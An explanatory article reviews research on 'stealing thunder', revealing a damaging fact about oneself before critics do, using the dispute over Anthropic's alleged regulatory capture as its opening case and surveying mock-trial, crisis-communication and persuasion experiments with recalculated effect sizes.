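# Stealing thunder: disclosing one's own interests before critics attack one's motives

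## What is stealing thunder, and why would someone accused of bad motives use it?

Stealing thunder is the practice of revealing a damaging fact about oneself before someone else does. Trial lawyers use it for facts such as a client's criminal record, and psychologists have studied it in mock trials since the early 1990s. It is also relevant to people who warn of a danger, because critics often attack their motives. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that he was "deeply afraid" of what AI systems might become. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

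### Why an attack on motives can work

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives an older example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Sacks charged that Anthropic stirred up fear, which produced a frenzy of state regulation that hurt startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) notes that he quoted Clark's essay in his post, but the sentences the press reproduced don't answer Clark's reasons. Clark had written, for instance, that his company's newest model showed more signs of acting as though it knew it was a tool. Sacks's charge could be entirely true without showing whether Clark was right about this.

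This kind of reply is a motive attack, which targets the speaker's reasons for sending a message instead of its content. People who give warnings also make such attacks. In the same essay, Clark remarked that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

Motive attacks can work because most listeners have no way to check the message. Few people outside an AI company can test its unreleased models, so most people judge the speaker instead. Source credibility is how far an audience believes that a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and would tell it (trustworthiness). In a case like Clark's the two conflict, because the same job gives him both his knowledge of the models and his interest in how governments treat them. Sacks separated the two unusually clearly in a September 2026 post to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Townhall's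 *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told them "I don't see what you see in the lab", which more or less grants their expertise, and then told them to stop pretending that their motivation for slowing down was "purely altruistic".

Once a listener doubts a speaker's honesty, expertise stops helping, since a well-informed person with bad intentions is better able to mislead. Source derogation means resisting a message by thinking less of the speaker. It takes little effort, because the listener needs no counterargument or knowledge of the subject and can apply the same low opinion to whatever the speaker says next. Denial is a weak defence, because a self-interested speaker would make the same denial. The law professor Kathryn Stanchi reviews some evidence for this from advertising in *Playing with Fire* (2008). When audiences thought that a speaker was selling something,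 rebutting objections did not make the speaker more credible. She writes that this may be because people are sceptical of a rebuttal from someone with "an axe to grind".

Attacks on a speaker's motives usually point to a stake, meaning a standing interest that could bias the speaker, such as funding, community ties or commercial gain. The Townhall columnist used all three against Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the industry. The column said that Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of an early Anthropic investor, that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups received money through a fund linked to another investor, and that Anthropic stood to profit from rules that startups could not afford. Even if these claims are all accurate, they don't settle whether the warning was right.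 Having a stake is also not misconduct, and nearly everyone who knows a field from the inside has one.

### Four options for the messenger

Suppose a speaker has a stake that critics could use against them, and has not yet given the warning. The simplest option is to give the warning without mentioning the stake. The stake may never come up, in which case it does no harm. If a critic does raise it, the audience learns about the stake and may also conclude that the speaker was hiding it.

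Another option is to disclose the interest before critics raise it, which is called stealing thunder. Clark could have written that he had a financial interest in Anthropic's success and that strict rules could burden its smaller competitors more heavily. In his essay, he mentions his company and his feeling of responsibility for its role, but not how regulation might benefit Anthropic.

A speaker can also warn the audience of a coming attack and answer a weak form of it in advance. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. Stanchi explains that the warning makes listeners feel that something they believe is under threat, which moves them to defend it, and the answer shows them how a defence might go. A speaker using inoculation would tell the audience that critics will call their warning a plot against startups, and then explain why that is wrong. This need not reveal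 anything new about the speaker, and a speaker can disclose a fact without mentioning critics. People often do both at once, which makes the effects hard to separate.

Finally, the speaker can wait and turn to reputation repair, which is what a person or organisation says and does after damaging information is out. Clark did this in 2025. The Decoder, in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, reports that he called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

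### From trial practice to the laboratory

The name and the idea come from trial lawyers, who also call the tactic "drawing the sting" or "pricking the boil". J. W. McElhaney's article *Stealing Their Thunder* appeared in the journal *Litigation* in 1987. In an American trial, witnesses answer questions from the side that called them (direct examination) before the opponent questions them (cross-examination), so the side with an awkward fact can mention it first. The defence did this in *Ohler v. United States*, after a customs inspector found about eighty-one pounds of marijuana in Maria Ohler's van at the Mexican border in 1997. Before trial, the government asked the court to admit her 1993 felony conviction for possessing methamphetamine, and the defence brought it up on direct examination to lessen its impact.

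Not all lawyers thought this wise. Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby argued for silence. Their sponsorship theory, as Stanchi describes it, holds that jurors see a lawyer as a hired gun who presents the best case available. If that case includes a bad fact, jurors infer that the fact must be important and that they have already heard the most favorable version of it. Any explanation the lawyer gives sounds self-serving. On this view, a lawyer whose client claims employment discrimination should not mention that an earlier employer also fired her. If the other side brings it up, the lawyer can still tell the jury that the earlier job is irrelevant, and will be more credible for not having raised it.

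Lawyers who favored disclosure expected jurors to forgive a weakness that a lawyer admits and to punish one that a lawyer seems to hide. They also wanted to describe the bad fact before their opponents did. Williams and colleagues, the psychologists who ran the best-known early experiments, wrote that lawyers unanimously advised against ever withholding a bad fact. That seems to overstate the agreement, since Klonoff and Colby disagreed, but it was certainly the common view among trial lawyers.

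Both camps were making claims about how jurors react, which experiments can test. In 1993 Douglas Rice and Ellen Leggett showed people videotaped opening statements from a mock suit against a carmaker over a fatal accident. The driver had been drinking. In one version, his family's lawyer didn't mention the drinking and the defence made full use of it. In the other, the family's lawyer raised and answered the point first. Comparing the two can show whether it is better to raise a damaging fact first than to let the opponent reveal it. But the drinking came up in both versions, so the study cannot show what a lawyer loses by mentioning a fact that might never have come out.

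Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, added the missing version. They defined stealing thunder as revealing negative information about oneself, or about one's client, before another person reveals or elicits it. Their first study gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's earlier convictions for the same crime:

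- **Volunteered** ("stolen thunder" in the research papers): the defence lawyer brought up the convictions, and the prosecutor then repeated them.
- **Exposed** ("thunder"): the prosecutor brought them up.
- **Absent** ("no thunder"): nobody mentioned them.

A second study gave 148 students a civil trial about a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. An expert witness for the worker's side had used medical records to identify the cause of the cancer, but he had testified in an earlier trial that this method was not scientifically valid. Depending on the version of the trial, he disclosed the earlier testimony himself, the opposing lawyer brought it up, or it was never mentioned.

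### What the three conditions measure

The difference between the exposed and absent conditions is the harm the fact does when an opponent reveals it. If there is no difference, disclosing first has no harm to reduce. The difference between the volunteered and exposed conditions is the benefit of going first, since the audience learns the fact in both and only the first source differs. The difference between the volunteered and absent conditions is the harm of disclosing the fact at all.

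Advocates of the tactic tend to quote the benefit of going first. A speaker who might get away with silence needs the cost of speaking as well, and the two together give a rule. Call the average trust in the speaker $T_A$ when the fact is absent, $T_V$ when the speaker volunteers it and $T_E$ when someone else exposes it. A speaker who volunteers loses $T_A - T_V$ for certain. A silent speaker loses $T_A - T_E$, but only if exposure happens, which has some probability $p$. The expected losses are equal when

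$$p^* = \frac{T_A - T_V}{T_A - T_E}$$

This $p^*$ is the break-even probability, the chance of exposure above which volunteering a fact loses less trust than keeping silent. With invented trust scores of 60 when the fact is absent, 55 when it is volunteered and 40 when it is exposed, $p^*$ is 5/20, or 25%. If volunteering loses no trust, $p^*$ is zero and a speaker should volunteer the fact if there is any chance of exposure. If volunteering does as much damage as exposure, $p^*$ is 1 and silence is never worse.

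The assault trial varied more than who raised the old convictions. As Stanchi points out, the defence argued that the convictions were irrelevant in the volunteered version but not in the exposed one, and the judge repeated that argument to the jury. The difference between the two versions therefore combines the effect of going first with the effect of having an answer. The asbestos trial is a cleaner comparison because the witness gave the same explanation, that as an expert he could testify for both sides, whether he or the opposing lawyer raised the matter.

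Klonoff and Colby objected that such experiments mostly compare a lawyer who volunteers a fact with one who makes no reply when the opponent uses it. The objection is a good one, because few real lawyers or public figures would stay silent at that point. Of the four options, the basic design tests volunteering and silence, including both ways that silence can turn out. It leaves out inoculation without disclosure, and it tests answering afterwards only if the experimenters write a rebuttal into the exposed version.

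### Apologies, two-sided messages and compulsory disclosure

Stealing thunder differs from an apology in that the speaker need not accept blame or express regret. The speaker does not even have to put the fact in a good light. In Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005), Kipling Williams says that a lawyer who simply states a client's ten-year-old conviction does as much good as one who adds that the client has since turned his life around. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, likewise report that the tactic worked on mock jurors without any attempt to play the fact down. The difference from an apology matters when people disclose their interests, because a person who takes a salary from an AI company, or a grant from a donor who worries about AI, may have nothing to apologise for.

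A two-sided message is one that also states opposing points. A politician gives a two-sided message if she grants that some people expect her economic policy to raise unemployment and then says why they are wrong. If she adds that she owns shares in a firm that would profit from the policy, she has stolen thunder, because she has disclosed something about herself rather than an objection to the policy. The difference is less clear in court, where a bad fact about the defendant is also an argument for conviction. It still matters, because advice for one does not carry over to the other. Stanchi reports that messages that raise an opposing point and leave it unanswered persuade less well than messages that ignore it. This seems to conflict with the mock jurors' tolerance for a bare admission.

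Compulsory disclosure is different again because the speaker has no choice about making it. American lawyers must tell a court about directly adverse legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction if their opponents have not cited it. Many scientific journals require authors to list their funding. Companies that want to sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that these ranged from human extinction to the reputation of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The finance professor Jay Ritter said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of this kind are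 common.

An audience that knows about such a rule has little reason to see compliance as candour, although a company still has some choice over how frank to be. People who hear a speech or read a newspaper article may never open the document containing the disclosure, so a critic could still reveal the fact to them, and the speaker or writer could still volunteer it first.

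## Does volunteering damaging information reduce the harm it does?

In most experiments, people who learn a damaging fact from the person concerned think better of that person than people who learn it from someone else. The size of the benefit is less certain. Several small studies show a large benefit, the largest dataset shows a modest one, and two master's students who looked for it mostly failed to find it.

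### Mock trials, scandals and a request for a date

In both of their mock trials, Williams and colleagues found that the damaging fact did significantly less harm when the defence lawyer or the expert witness volunteered it than when the opposing lawyer exposed it. (A significant difference is one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.) The mock jurors in the assault case were introductory psychology students at two large universities in the American Midwest, who read or heard the trial. The benefit held in this case even though the prosecutor repeated the old convictions, as a real opponent would, which makes the case more realistic than most later experiments.

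The jurors gave a yes-or-no verdict and also rated the speaker. In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) criticises those ratings. Williams and colleagues had built one scale from three questions, one each on how trustworthy, prepared and convincing the speaker was, so a high score could mean that jurors thought the speaker honest or merely good at the job.

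Much of the other early evidence was never published in a journal, and most readers know it only through other researchers' summaries. A 1992 study by Baldwin compared reactions to a politician running for re-election when he disclosed his own scandal, when a newspaper disclosed it, and when nobody mentioned it. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports that volunteering the scandal raised people's liking for him, and their willingness to vote for him, almost to the levels found when nobody mentioned it. According to Kotowski, Ondrus and Williams got much the same result with a political candidate in 1995.

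In Zablocki's 1996 study, an actor working for the experimenter asked participants for a date, face to face, after recently catching a curable sexually transmitted disease. Kotowski reports that 70% agreed when the actor volunteered this, 50% when someone else exposed it and 60% when nobody mentioned it. Unusually, the actor did better by volunteering the fact than by successfully hiding it. In the courtroom and election studies, speakers did best when the fact stayed hidden, worse when they volunteered it and worst when it was exposed.

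Kotowski noticed that the benefit seemed largest in the dating study, smaller in the election studies and smallest in court. He points out that this ranking means little because the studies measured different outcomes (agreement to a date, ratings of persuasiveness and verdicts). For example, a juror may trust a defendant much more after a disclosure and still vote to convict.

### A drug company that admitted a side effect

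Public relations researchers took up the tactic for handling organisational crises. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing thunder*, examined what happens when an organisation breaks the news of its own crisis before the media discover it. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, cite that article among research in which people judged wrongdoers more kindly after a confession than after an exposure. In the *Weathering the crisis* (2016) experiment, the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them.

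Fennis and Stroebe's first study produced the most dramatic result. In it, 65 Dutch undergraduates read an article, supposedly from a large newspaper's website, about an invented drug company called AescuMed. The article said research had shown that the company's cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In one version, AescuMed's own board called a press conference to present the finding. In the other, an invented agency that monitored side effects had discovered it. At the end of the questionnaire, each student could fill in a coupon to order a free health-check CD-ROM from AescuMed. Of the 34 students who had read that the company revealed the problem itself, 20 (59%) ordered the CD-ROM, compared with 4 of the 31 (13%) who had read that the agency revealed it.

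One strength of the study is that it measured what the students did, whereas most experiments in this field only collect ratings. But with so few participants, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between about 26 and 66 percentage points, and a gap of less than about 24 points would not have been statistically significant. Because journals prefer positive results, the effects in published small studies tend to be overestimates.

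The study also had no condition without the damaging information, so it does not show how much damage remained after the company disclosed it first. The side effect, a headache, was also fairly mild. Fennis and Stroebe then measured trust directly in two further studies, with 71 and 74 students, and found a gain only for firms that already had a poor reputation.

### Six pooled experiments

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues have far more data than anyone else, from six experiments with 1,573 undergraduates. Five of the experiments were in Canada and one was in Spain. They describe one experiment in detail and pool it with the other five, which they call their "file drawer" studies, a term for results that researchers never publish. Failed studies tend to go unpublished, so including unpublished studies removes one common source of exaggeration.

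Every participant read about a man called Brian, who was a politician in four of the experiments and, in two, a doctor whose poor care had led to complications for a patient. In the experiment that the researchers describe in full, he was a politician who had spoken out against corruption and whose team had then accepted money from a donor on a prohibited list. A committee that oversees political donations revealed this in the exposed version, while Brian revealed it himself in the volunteered version. Other participants read a longer confession in which Brian also explained why he was coming forward or how he had found the problem, and they trusted him somewhat more than those who read the plain confession.

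That experiment had 201 participants in five groups of about 40, who rated Brian from 1 to 9 on several questions. His average trustworthiness was 3.76 when the committee exposed the donation and 4.75 when he volunteered it. His expertise rating also rose, from 4.66 to 5.40. His credibility rating, based only on how "credible" and "believable" he seemed, rose from 4.34 to 4.90, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Even when he volunteered the donation, his trustworthiness stayed below the middle of the scale, so going first only reduced distrust. None of the six experiments had a condition without the damaging information, either.

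Many participants were unclear about who had broken the news. Asked whether Brian had publicly admitted his behaviour, again on a scale from 1 to 9, those who read that the committee exposed him averaged 4.28 and those who read his own confession averaged 6.00. If everyone had understood the story, the averages should have been close to 1 and 9. This confusion probably weakened the effect, though newspaper readers are unlikely to be more attentive.

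Across all six experiments, volunteering damaging information led to better ratings on every measure than having it exposed. The gains, expressed as correlations (r), were .13 for trustworthiness (margin of error .09 to .17), .09 for credibility and .08 for expertise. There was no sign that the effect depended on whether Brian was a politician or a doctor. Participants trusted him more as a doctor, and that difference (r = .20) was larger than the gain from volunteering the information.

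### What a correlation of .13 amounts to

The correlation would be 0 if it made no difference who revealed the fact, and 1 if nothing else made any difference. If trust were a yes-or-no decision and half of all participants said yes, a correlation of .13 would mean that about 56.5% trusted the person who volunteered the fact and about 43.5% trusted the person whom someone else exposed. Fennis and Stroebe's 46 points and Zablocki's 20 look large next to that gap of 13 points.

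Another way is to count in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and an r of .13 gives a d of 0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one picked at random a participant who had read the confession and another who had read the exposure, the first would give the higher trust rating about 57 times in 100.

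This seems too low, however, for the data that the team reports. In the experiment with 201 students, the standard errors printed with the averages imply that individual trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The gap between the two versions was one point, or

$$d \approx \frac{4.75 - 3.76}{1.8} \approx 0.55$$

The pooled data support the same conclusion. The team's test statistic for trustworthiness (t, the size of a gap divided by its standard error) is 6.97. If participants were spread fairly evenly, each of the two versions had between 300 and 360 readers, and a t of 6.97 also means a gap of a little over half a standard deviation, or about 63% against 37% on the yes-or-no decision. The mismatch probably arises partly because the team calculated r over everybody in the data, including the people who read longer confessions, while a comparison of two groups should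 use only those two.

The article also seems to contain an error. It reports an r of .13, with the same margin of error, for both the plain confession and the extra gain from a longer one, although the t for the extra gain is only 3.61. The two effects cannot both be .13. The ratio of r to t in the team's other comparisons suggests that .13 belongs to the plain confession and that the extra gain is nearer .07.

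The benefit to trust is between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, and half is the better estimate for this kind of story. Psychologists usually call that a medium-sized effect. It is much smaller than the effect Fennis and Stroebe found. Their percentages convert to an r of about .48 by the usual method for two groups.

### Two theses that looked for the effect

To test the tactic in several settings with the same measures, Kotowski gave 180 undergraduates a booklet with three stories, one legal, one about a job interview and one about a personal relationship. In the job interview story, the damaging fact was that the applicant, who wanted to be a bank teller, had lost an earlier job for stealing money. There were six versions of the booklet, each read by 30 students. In one version nobody mentioned the damaging fact, in another someone else exposed it, and in the other four the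 person volunteered it. Those four varied in whether readers knew that somebody else could have revealed the fact and whether the person went on to rebut it.

The students rated the person's credibility from 1 to 7 and persuasiveness from 1 to 100. The volunteered column averages Kotowski's four versions.

| Story and measure | Volunteered | Exposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, credibility | 3.87 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
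| Job interview, credibility | 3.87 | 3.44 | 4.66 |
| Relationship, credibility | 4.95 | 4.56 | 4.76 |
| Legal, persuasiveness | 44.7 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Job interview, persuasiveness | 44.2 | 53.2 | 66.7 |
| Relationship, persuasiveness | 57.9 | 50.3 | 58.9 |

Kotowski compared each volunteered version separately with the exposed one. Only one of these twelve comparisons was significant for credibility, and none was for persuasiveness. He concluded that the effect was less robust than Williams and his colleagues had claimed.

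Kotowski's credibility ratings favor the tactic more than that conclusion suggests. In all twelve comparisons, the average rating was higher when the person volunteered the information than when someone else exposed it. With the four comparisons in each story combined, the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations in the legal story, 0.55 in the job interview and 0.5 in the relationship story. The last two are as large as the gap in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiments. With 30 people in each group, Kotowski's separate tests would more often than not miss a true gap of half a standard deviation, which is about the size that larger samples suggest. The agreement across all twelve comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the four within each story use the same 30 exposed readers, and the same students read all three stories.

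The legal story was a weak test of the tactic because exposure lowered credibility there only slightly, from 3.90 to 3.71, leaving almost no harm to reduce.

Volunteering damaging information can make someone more credible without making them more persuasive. The job applicant who volunteered the theft was rated more credible than the one whom somebody else exposed, but less persuasive, with a score of 44 against 53. All four volunteered versions were significantly less persuasive than saying nothing, while the exposed version was not. The gap between volunteering and exposure could be due to chance, since ratings varied enormously from student to student. Alternatively, readers may have doubted the accusation when it came from someone else but believed the applicant's own admission, and a bank has an obvious reason not to hire a thief, even an honest one.

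Kotowski blamed boredom. The booklet ran to 25 pages, students complained about it, and he had to collect 33 of the 180 booklets again because so many answers were blank. He suggested that people who don't care about a judgement pay no attention to who revealed the damaging information. He may be right, but he thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and he found no new effects when he looked only at the story each student read first. Even if he is right, this offers little reassurance to someone addressing the public, since most people care little about most news.

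Kathrine Williams (not the Kipling Williams of the mock trials) tested stealing thunder face to face in *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction* (2011), a University of Tennessee thesis supervised by Kotowski. Her 120 participants met an actor and learned something unflattering about the actor from the actor, from the experimenter or not at all. She then measured how much they liked the actor. The results were largely inconsistent with her hypotheses, and she thought that poor execution and unreliable measures might be to blame. By her own account, then, the thesis is weak evidence in either direction, but it is a reminder that Zablocki's result, which also came from a live meeting, has not been easy to repeat.

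### From students to the public

Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of stealing thunder, which would statistically combine the results of the studies. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled only their own experiments. The closest is a 1994 meta-analysis by Collins and Miller, cited by Kathrine Williams, of self-disclosure in general, in which strangers in laboratories came to like people who told them personal things. Most such disclosures are harmless, and no third party is waiting to make them, so the result is weak evidence about damaging facts. There also appears to be no preregistered replication, in which researchers publicly commit to a method of analysis before collecting data and then repeat an earlier experiment. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did fix their sample sizes before analysing the data, and they have put their data and materials online, where others can check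 the puzzling correlations.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six paired cases from Western and non-Western cultures, in which either the organisation or someone else broke the news of a crisis. They looked at the organisations' strategies, the framing of the messages and the public's emotions, and concluded that the tactic may not work in the same way, or as strongly, in every culture. Real crises are more relevant than invented ones, but organisations that choose to speak first may have milder problems or better managers, and six paired cases are too few to separate the effects of such differences from the effect of speaking first.

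Individual cases are even harder to interpret. In 2016 the tennis player Maria Sharapova announced at a press conference that she had taken a recently banned supplement. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues mention that she lost several major sponsors and gained widespread public support, and they suggest that their findings may help explain the support. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the authorities had announced her test result first.

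The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the experiments, and nearly all their participants were students. In the experiment with 201 Canadians, the average age was under 19 and more than two-thirds were women. Students may be more forgiving than other people, or may know less about politicians. The fact that Brian and AescuMed did not exist probably matters more. Participants had no earlier opinion of them, no loyalty to their side and nothing to lose by trusting them, so one sentence about who broke the news made up a large part of what they knew. With a well-known person or company, people would weigh the same sentence against everything they already believed.

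Most participants heard the damaging fact once, in a neutral account, with nobody arguing about it. In public life, an opponent may reply that the speaker confessed only to avoid being caught. The prosecutor in the assault trial did repeat the fact, which is some reassurance, but public figures face stronger attacks than that.

Fennis and Stroebe, Kotowski, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues all collected participants' answers within minutes of the story. People often remember a fact for longer than they remember its source. After a month, someone may recall that Brian took illegal money but not that Brian was the one who said so. The benefit of going first would then disappear, because the source was the only difference between the two versions.

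## Why does it work, and when does it stop working?

Psychologists have four main explanations for why going first helps. A confession may make the speaker seem more honest. It may make the fact seem less serious, because people assume that nobody volunteers anything terrible. It may make the fact less interesting, because it is no longer a secret. Or it may work mainly on people who aren't thinking hard and who take candour as a sign that the speaker is probably right. The honesty explanation has the best evidence, though no experiment has isolated it. The evidence on when going first stops helping is clearer. In the two studies that tested this most directly, the benefit disappeared once the audience saw the confession as an attempt to persuade them.

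### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners expect people to say what suits them, so they discount it. If a company praises its own drug, customers learn little, because the company would praise the drug whether or not it was any good. If the company says that the drug causes headaches, self-interest doesn't explain the statement, so the most likely explanation is that it is true. Customers may then conclude that the company is honest about other things too.

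Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested this idea in 1978. As Kotowski describes the experiment, the researchers first told participants about a speaker's background and the audience's views, which led participants to expect the speaker to take a particular side. Participants then read a transcript of the speech. When the speaker took the other side, they found the speech more persuasive and rated the speaker as more honest, sincere and open-minded. Researchers often cite this study alongside *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966) by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Stealing thunder: The influence of confession specificity and transgression severity*, cite both for the finding that people who argue against their own interest seem more trustworthy and so persuade better.

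Kotowski also retells a story from the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter who earned better tips than his colleagues. When a customer ordered a dish that wasn't good that evening, the waiter said so and recommended something slightly cheaper. Customers took him for an expert who was on their side, and they ordered and tipped more.

The speakers in the 1978 experiment argued for a conclusion that their audience did not expect from them, whereas a speaker who steals thunder still argues for the expected one. A defence lawyer who mentions a client's convictions still asks the jury to acquit, and a drug company that admits a side effect still wants to sell the drug. The admission goes against the speaker's interest, but the message as a whole serves it, so a sceptical listener can explain the admission as an attempt to limit the damage. The waiter's advice had the same weakness, since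 it cost him a little on one dish and paid him well over the evening, but his customers didn't see the pattern.

Some evidence suggests that admitting a weakness can work even without a rebuttal. According to Fennis and Stroebe, Kamins and Assael found in 1987 that advertisements admitting a weakness persuaded people better than ones that only praised the product, whether or not they went on to answer the point. This seems to conflict with Stanchi's report that raising an opposing point without answering it does harm. The results may differ because mentioning a flaw in one's own product is an admission, which can earn credit for honesty, while mentioning an argument against one's policy usually isn't an admission.

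Fennis and Stroebe add that when a third party reveals a damaging fact, people may suspect that the company was hiding it. Part of the benefit of going first would then come from avoiding this suspicion rather than from gaining credit for candour. Comparing the volunteered and exposed conditions cannot separate the two effects, because a speaker who volunteers the fact both avoids suspicion and gains credit.

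### Does credibility carry the effect?

If honesty is the reason, going first should improve the audience's verdict or opinion by way of the speaker's credibility. Statisticians call such an intermediate step a mediator. In a simple linear model, the whole benefit of volunteering, $c$, splits into two parts:

$$c = c' + ab$$

Here $a$ is the effect of volunteering on credibility, and $b$ is the effect of credibility on the outcome among people who heard the fact from the same source. The product $ab$ is the part of the benefit that passes through credibility, and $c'$ is the rest.

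Williams and colleagues found that credibility mediated the effect in both of their mock trials. Ten years later Dolnik and colleagues, including Williams, challenged that conclusion. By Kotowski's account, they found that volunteering damaging information made jurors' judgments more favorable and raised credibility, but that the improvement in judgments did not shrink significantly once they controlled for credibility.

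Kotowski thought that neither study settled the matter. He objected to the mixed scale that Williams and colleagues used, and complained that Dolnik and colleagues did not make clear how they had measured credibility and that neither team showed its scale to be reliable. The two scales may have measured different things. Jurors with different opinions may also have given the same score, since one might think a lawyer honest but badly prepared while another thinks the same lawyer polished but untrustworthy.

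He also argued that the test fails when there are several mediators. That objection seems weaker. If credibility accounted for only part of the benefit, controlling for it would still reduce the benefit, though not to zero. According to Kotowski, Dolnik and colleagues found no significant reduction. A simpler defense of the credibility explanation would be that the study was too small to detect one.

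Kotowski measured credibility with ten questions about expertise and ten about trustworthiness, but his readers hardly distinguished between the two. After he dropped six poor questions, scores on the two halves correlated at .94 in the legal story, .88 in the job interview and .99 in the relationship story, so he added them together. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues separated expertise from trustworthiness more successfully. Across their six experiments, Brian gained further trust when he explained his confession but did not seem any more expert.

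Fennis and Stroebe ran a mediation test in their third study, which involved an insurance company, and concluded that trust was behind the benefit. Their figures support a more modest claim. They wanted to explain why only a firm with a poor reputation gained from going first, and in standardised units the size of that pattern was 0.20 for overall opinion of the company. The same pattern for trust was 0.19, and trust predicted overall opinion with a coefficient of 0.22. The part that passed through trust was therefore

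$$ab = 0.19 \times 0.22 \approx 0.04$$

or about a fifth of the whole. The other four-fifths remained after they controlled for trust. But some of the remainder may be admiration for honesty under another name. To measure overall opinion, the researchers asked students to write down their thoughts and then subtracted the negative thoughts from the positive ones. One of the positive thoughts they quote is "it is good the company has had the guts to reveal the problem itself".

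In mediation tests like these, researchers randomly assign who reveals the fact, but they can't randomly assign how credible jurors find the speaker. A juror may rate the defence lawyer as more credible because they have already concluded that the defendant is innocent, and the test can't distinguish this from credibility influencing the verdict.

Even if credibility does affect people's conclusions, the effect may be small. In Kotowski's three stories, credibility correlated with persuasiveness at .40, .42 and .26. With a correlation of .40, raising credibility by half a standard deviation would raise persuasiveness by only about a fifth of a standard deviation (0.5 × 0.40). This may partly explain why Kotowski's job applicant became more credible, but no more persuasive, when he disclosed that an earlier employer had fired him for theft.

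### When the confession looks like a tactic

We would expect people to give less credit for honesty when a confession looks forced or calculated. In the most severe test of this, a mock trial by Dolnik and colleagues, stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. Otherwise it worked whether or not the opposing lawyer went on to mention the damaging fact. An opponent therefore gains little by repeating the admission, but a good deal by telling the audience why the speaker made it. This is a problem for anyone facing an attack on their motives, because the critic is already telling the audience why people say things.

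In *Weathering the crisis*, Sang Lee found much the same in business. The benefit of going first disappeared among participants explicitly aware that the organisation's message was meant to persuade them. Neither study reports that the benefit turned into a penalty. A speaker whose tactic is noticed would then end up about where they would have been if someone else had revealed their interests. In the break-even formula, $p^*$ rises to 1, which favours silence.

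A confession may also look more forced when discovery is likely. Someone gives up more by admitting to something that would have stayed secret than by admitting to something about to come out. Krylova, Longacre and Phillips (2018), in *Applicants with a Tarnished Past*, asked 184 people about a job applicant who disclosed past wrongdoing. The applicant either accepted responsibility or blamed others, and the chance of discovery was either low or high. People trusted applicants more when they accepted responsibility and discovery was unlikely than when they blamed others and discovery was imminent.

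Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite this as evidence that people believe a confession more when discovery is unlikely. That is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once, and blaming others could account for the whole gap. The study also found that disclosing first did not make people more willing to hire the applicant. Kotowski likewise found that it did not make the job applicant in his study more persuasive.

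Kotowski's experiment had a cleaner comparison. In half of the versions where the person volunteered the fact, an added sentence told readers that someone else could have revealed it. The job applicant, for example, knew that the bank would run a background check. Kotowski expected this to make the person less credible. It did in five of the six comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and was not significant in any story. The test was also weak, since Kotowski's checks suggest that in the legal and job stories the added sentence only slightly changed how likely readers thought exposure was.

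The possibility of exposure therefore seems to do a confessor little harm when nobody draws attention to it. Jurors always know that an opponent may bring up bad facts, and the tactic works on them anyway. It harms the confessor when someone tells the audience to see the confession as a manoeuvre.

Excuses can also make a confession look calculated. In Kotowski's relationship story, a character called Kelly admits to having a sexually transmitted infection. In two of the four versions where Kelly volunteers this, Kelly adds that it doesn't seem possible and that a second doctor is going to check. Readers found Kelly significantly less persuasive with this addition, giving average scores of about 54 out of 100, compared with 62 without it. Kotowski thought the addition sounded like an attempt to get out of the admission. He also warned that the result might be a fluke, which is reasonable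 because he ran many tests and few were significant.

A speaker can gain more trust by explaining why they confessed rather than why they committed the offence. In Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiment with 201 students, telling readers that Brian came forward to avoid breaking the public's trust and because dishonesty is unjust raised his trustworthiness from 4.75 to 5.63 on a nine-point scale. Describing the long investigation in which he and his team found the illegal donation raised it to 5.73. Giving both explanations did no better than giving one (5.58). Across all six experiments, an explanation added roughly half as much trust as confessing first did.

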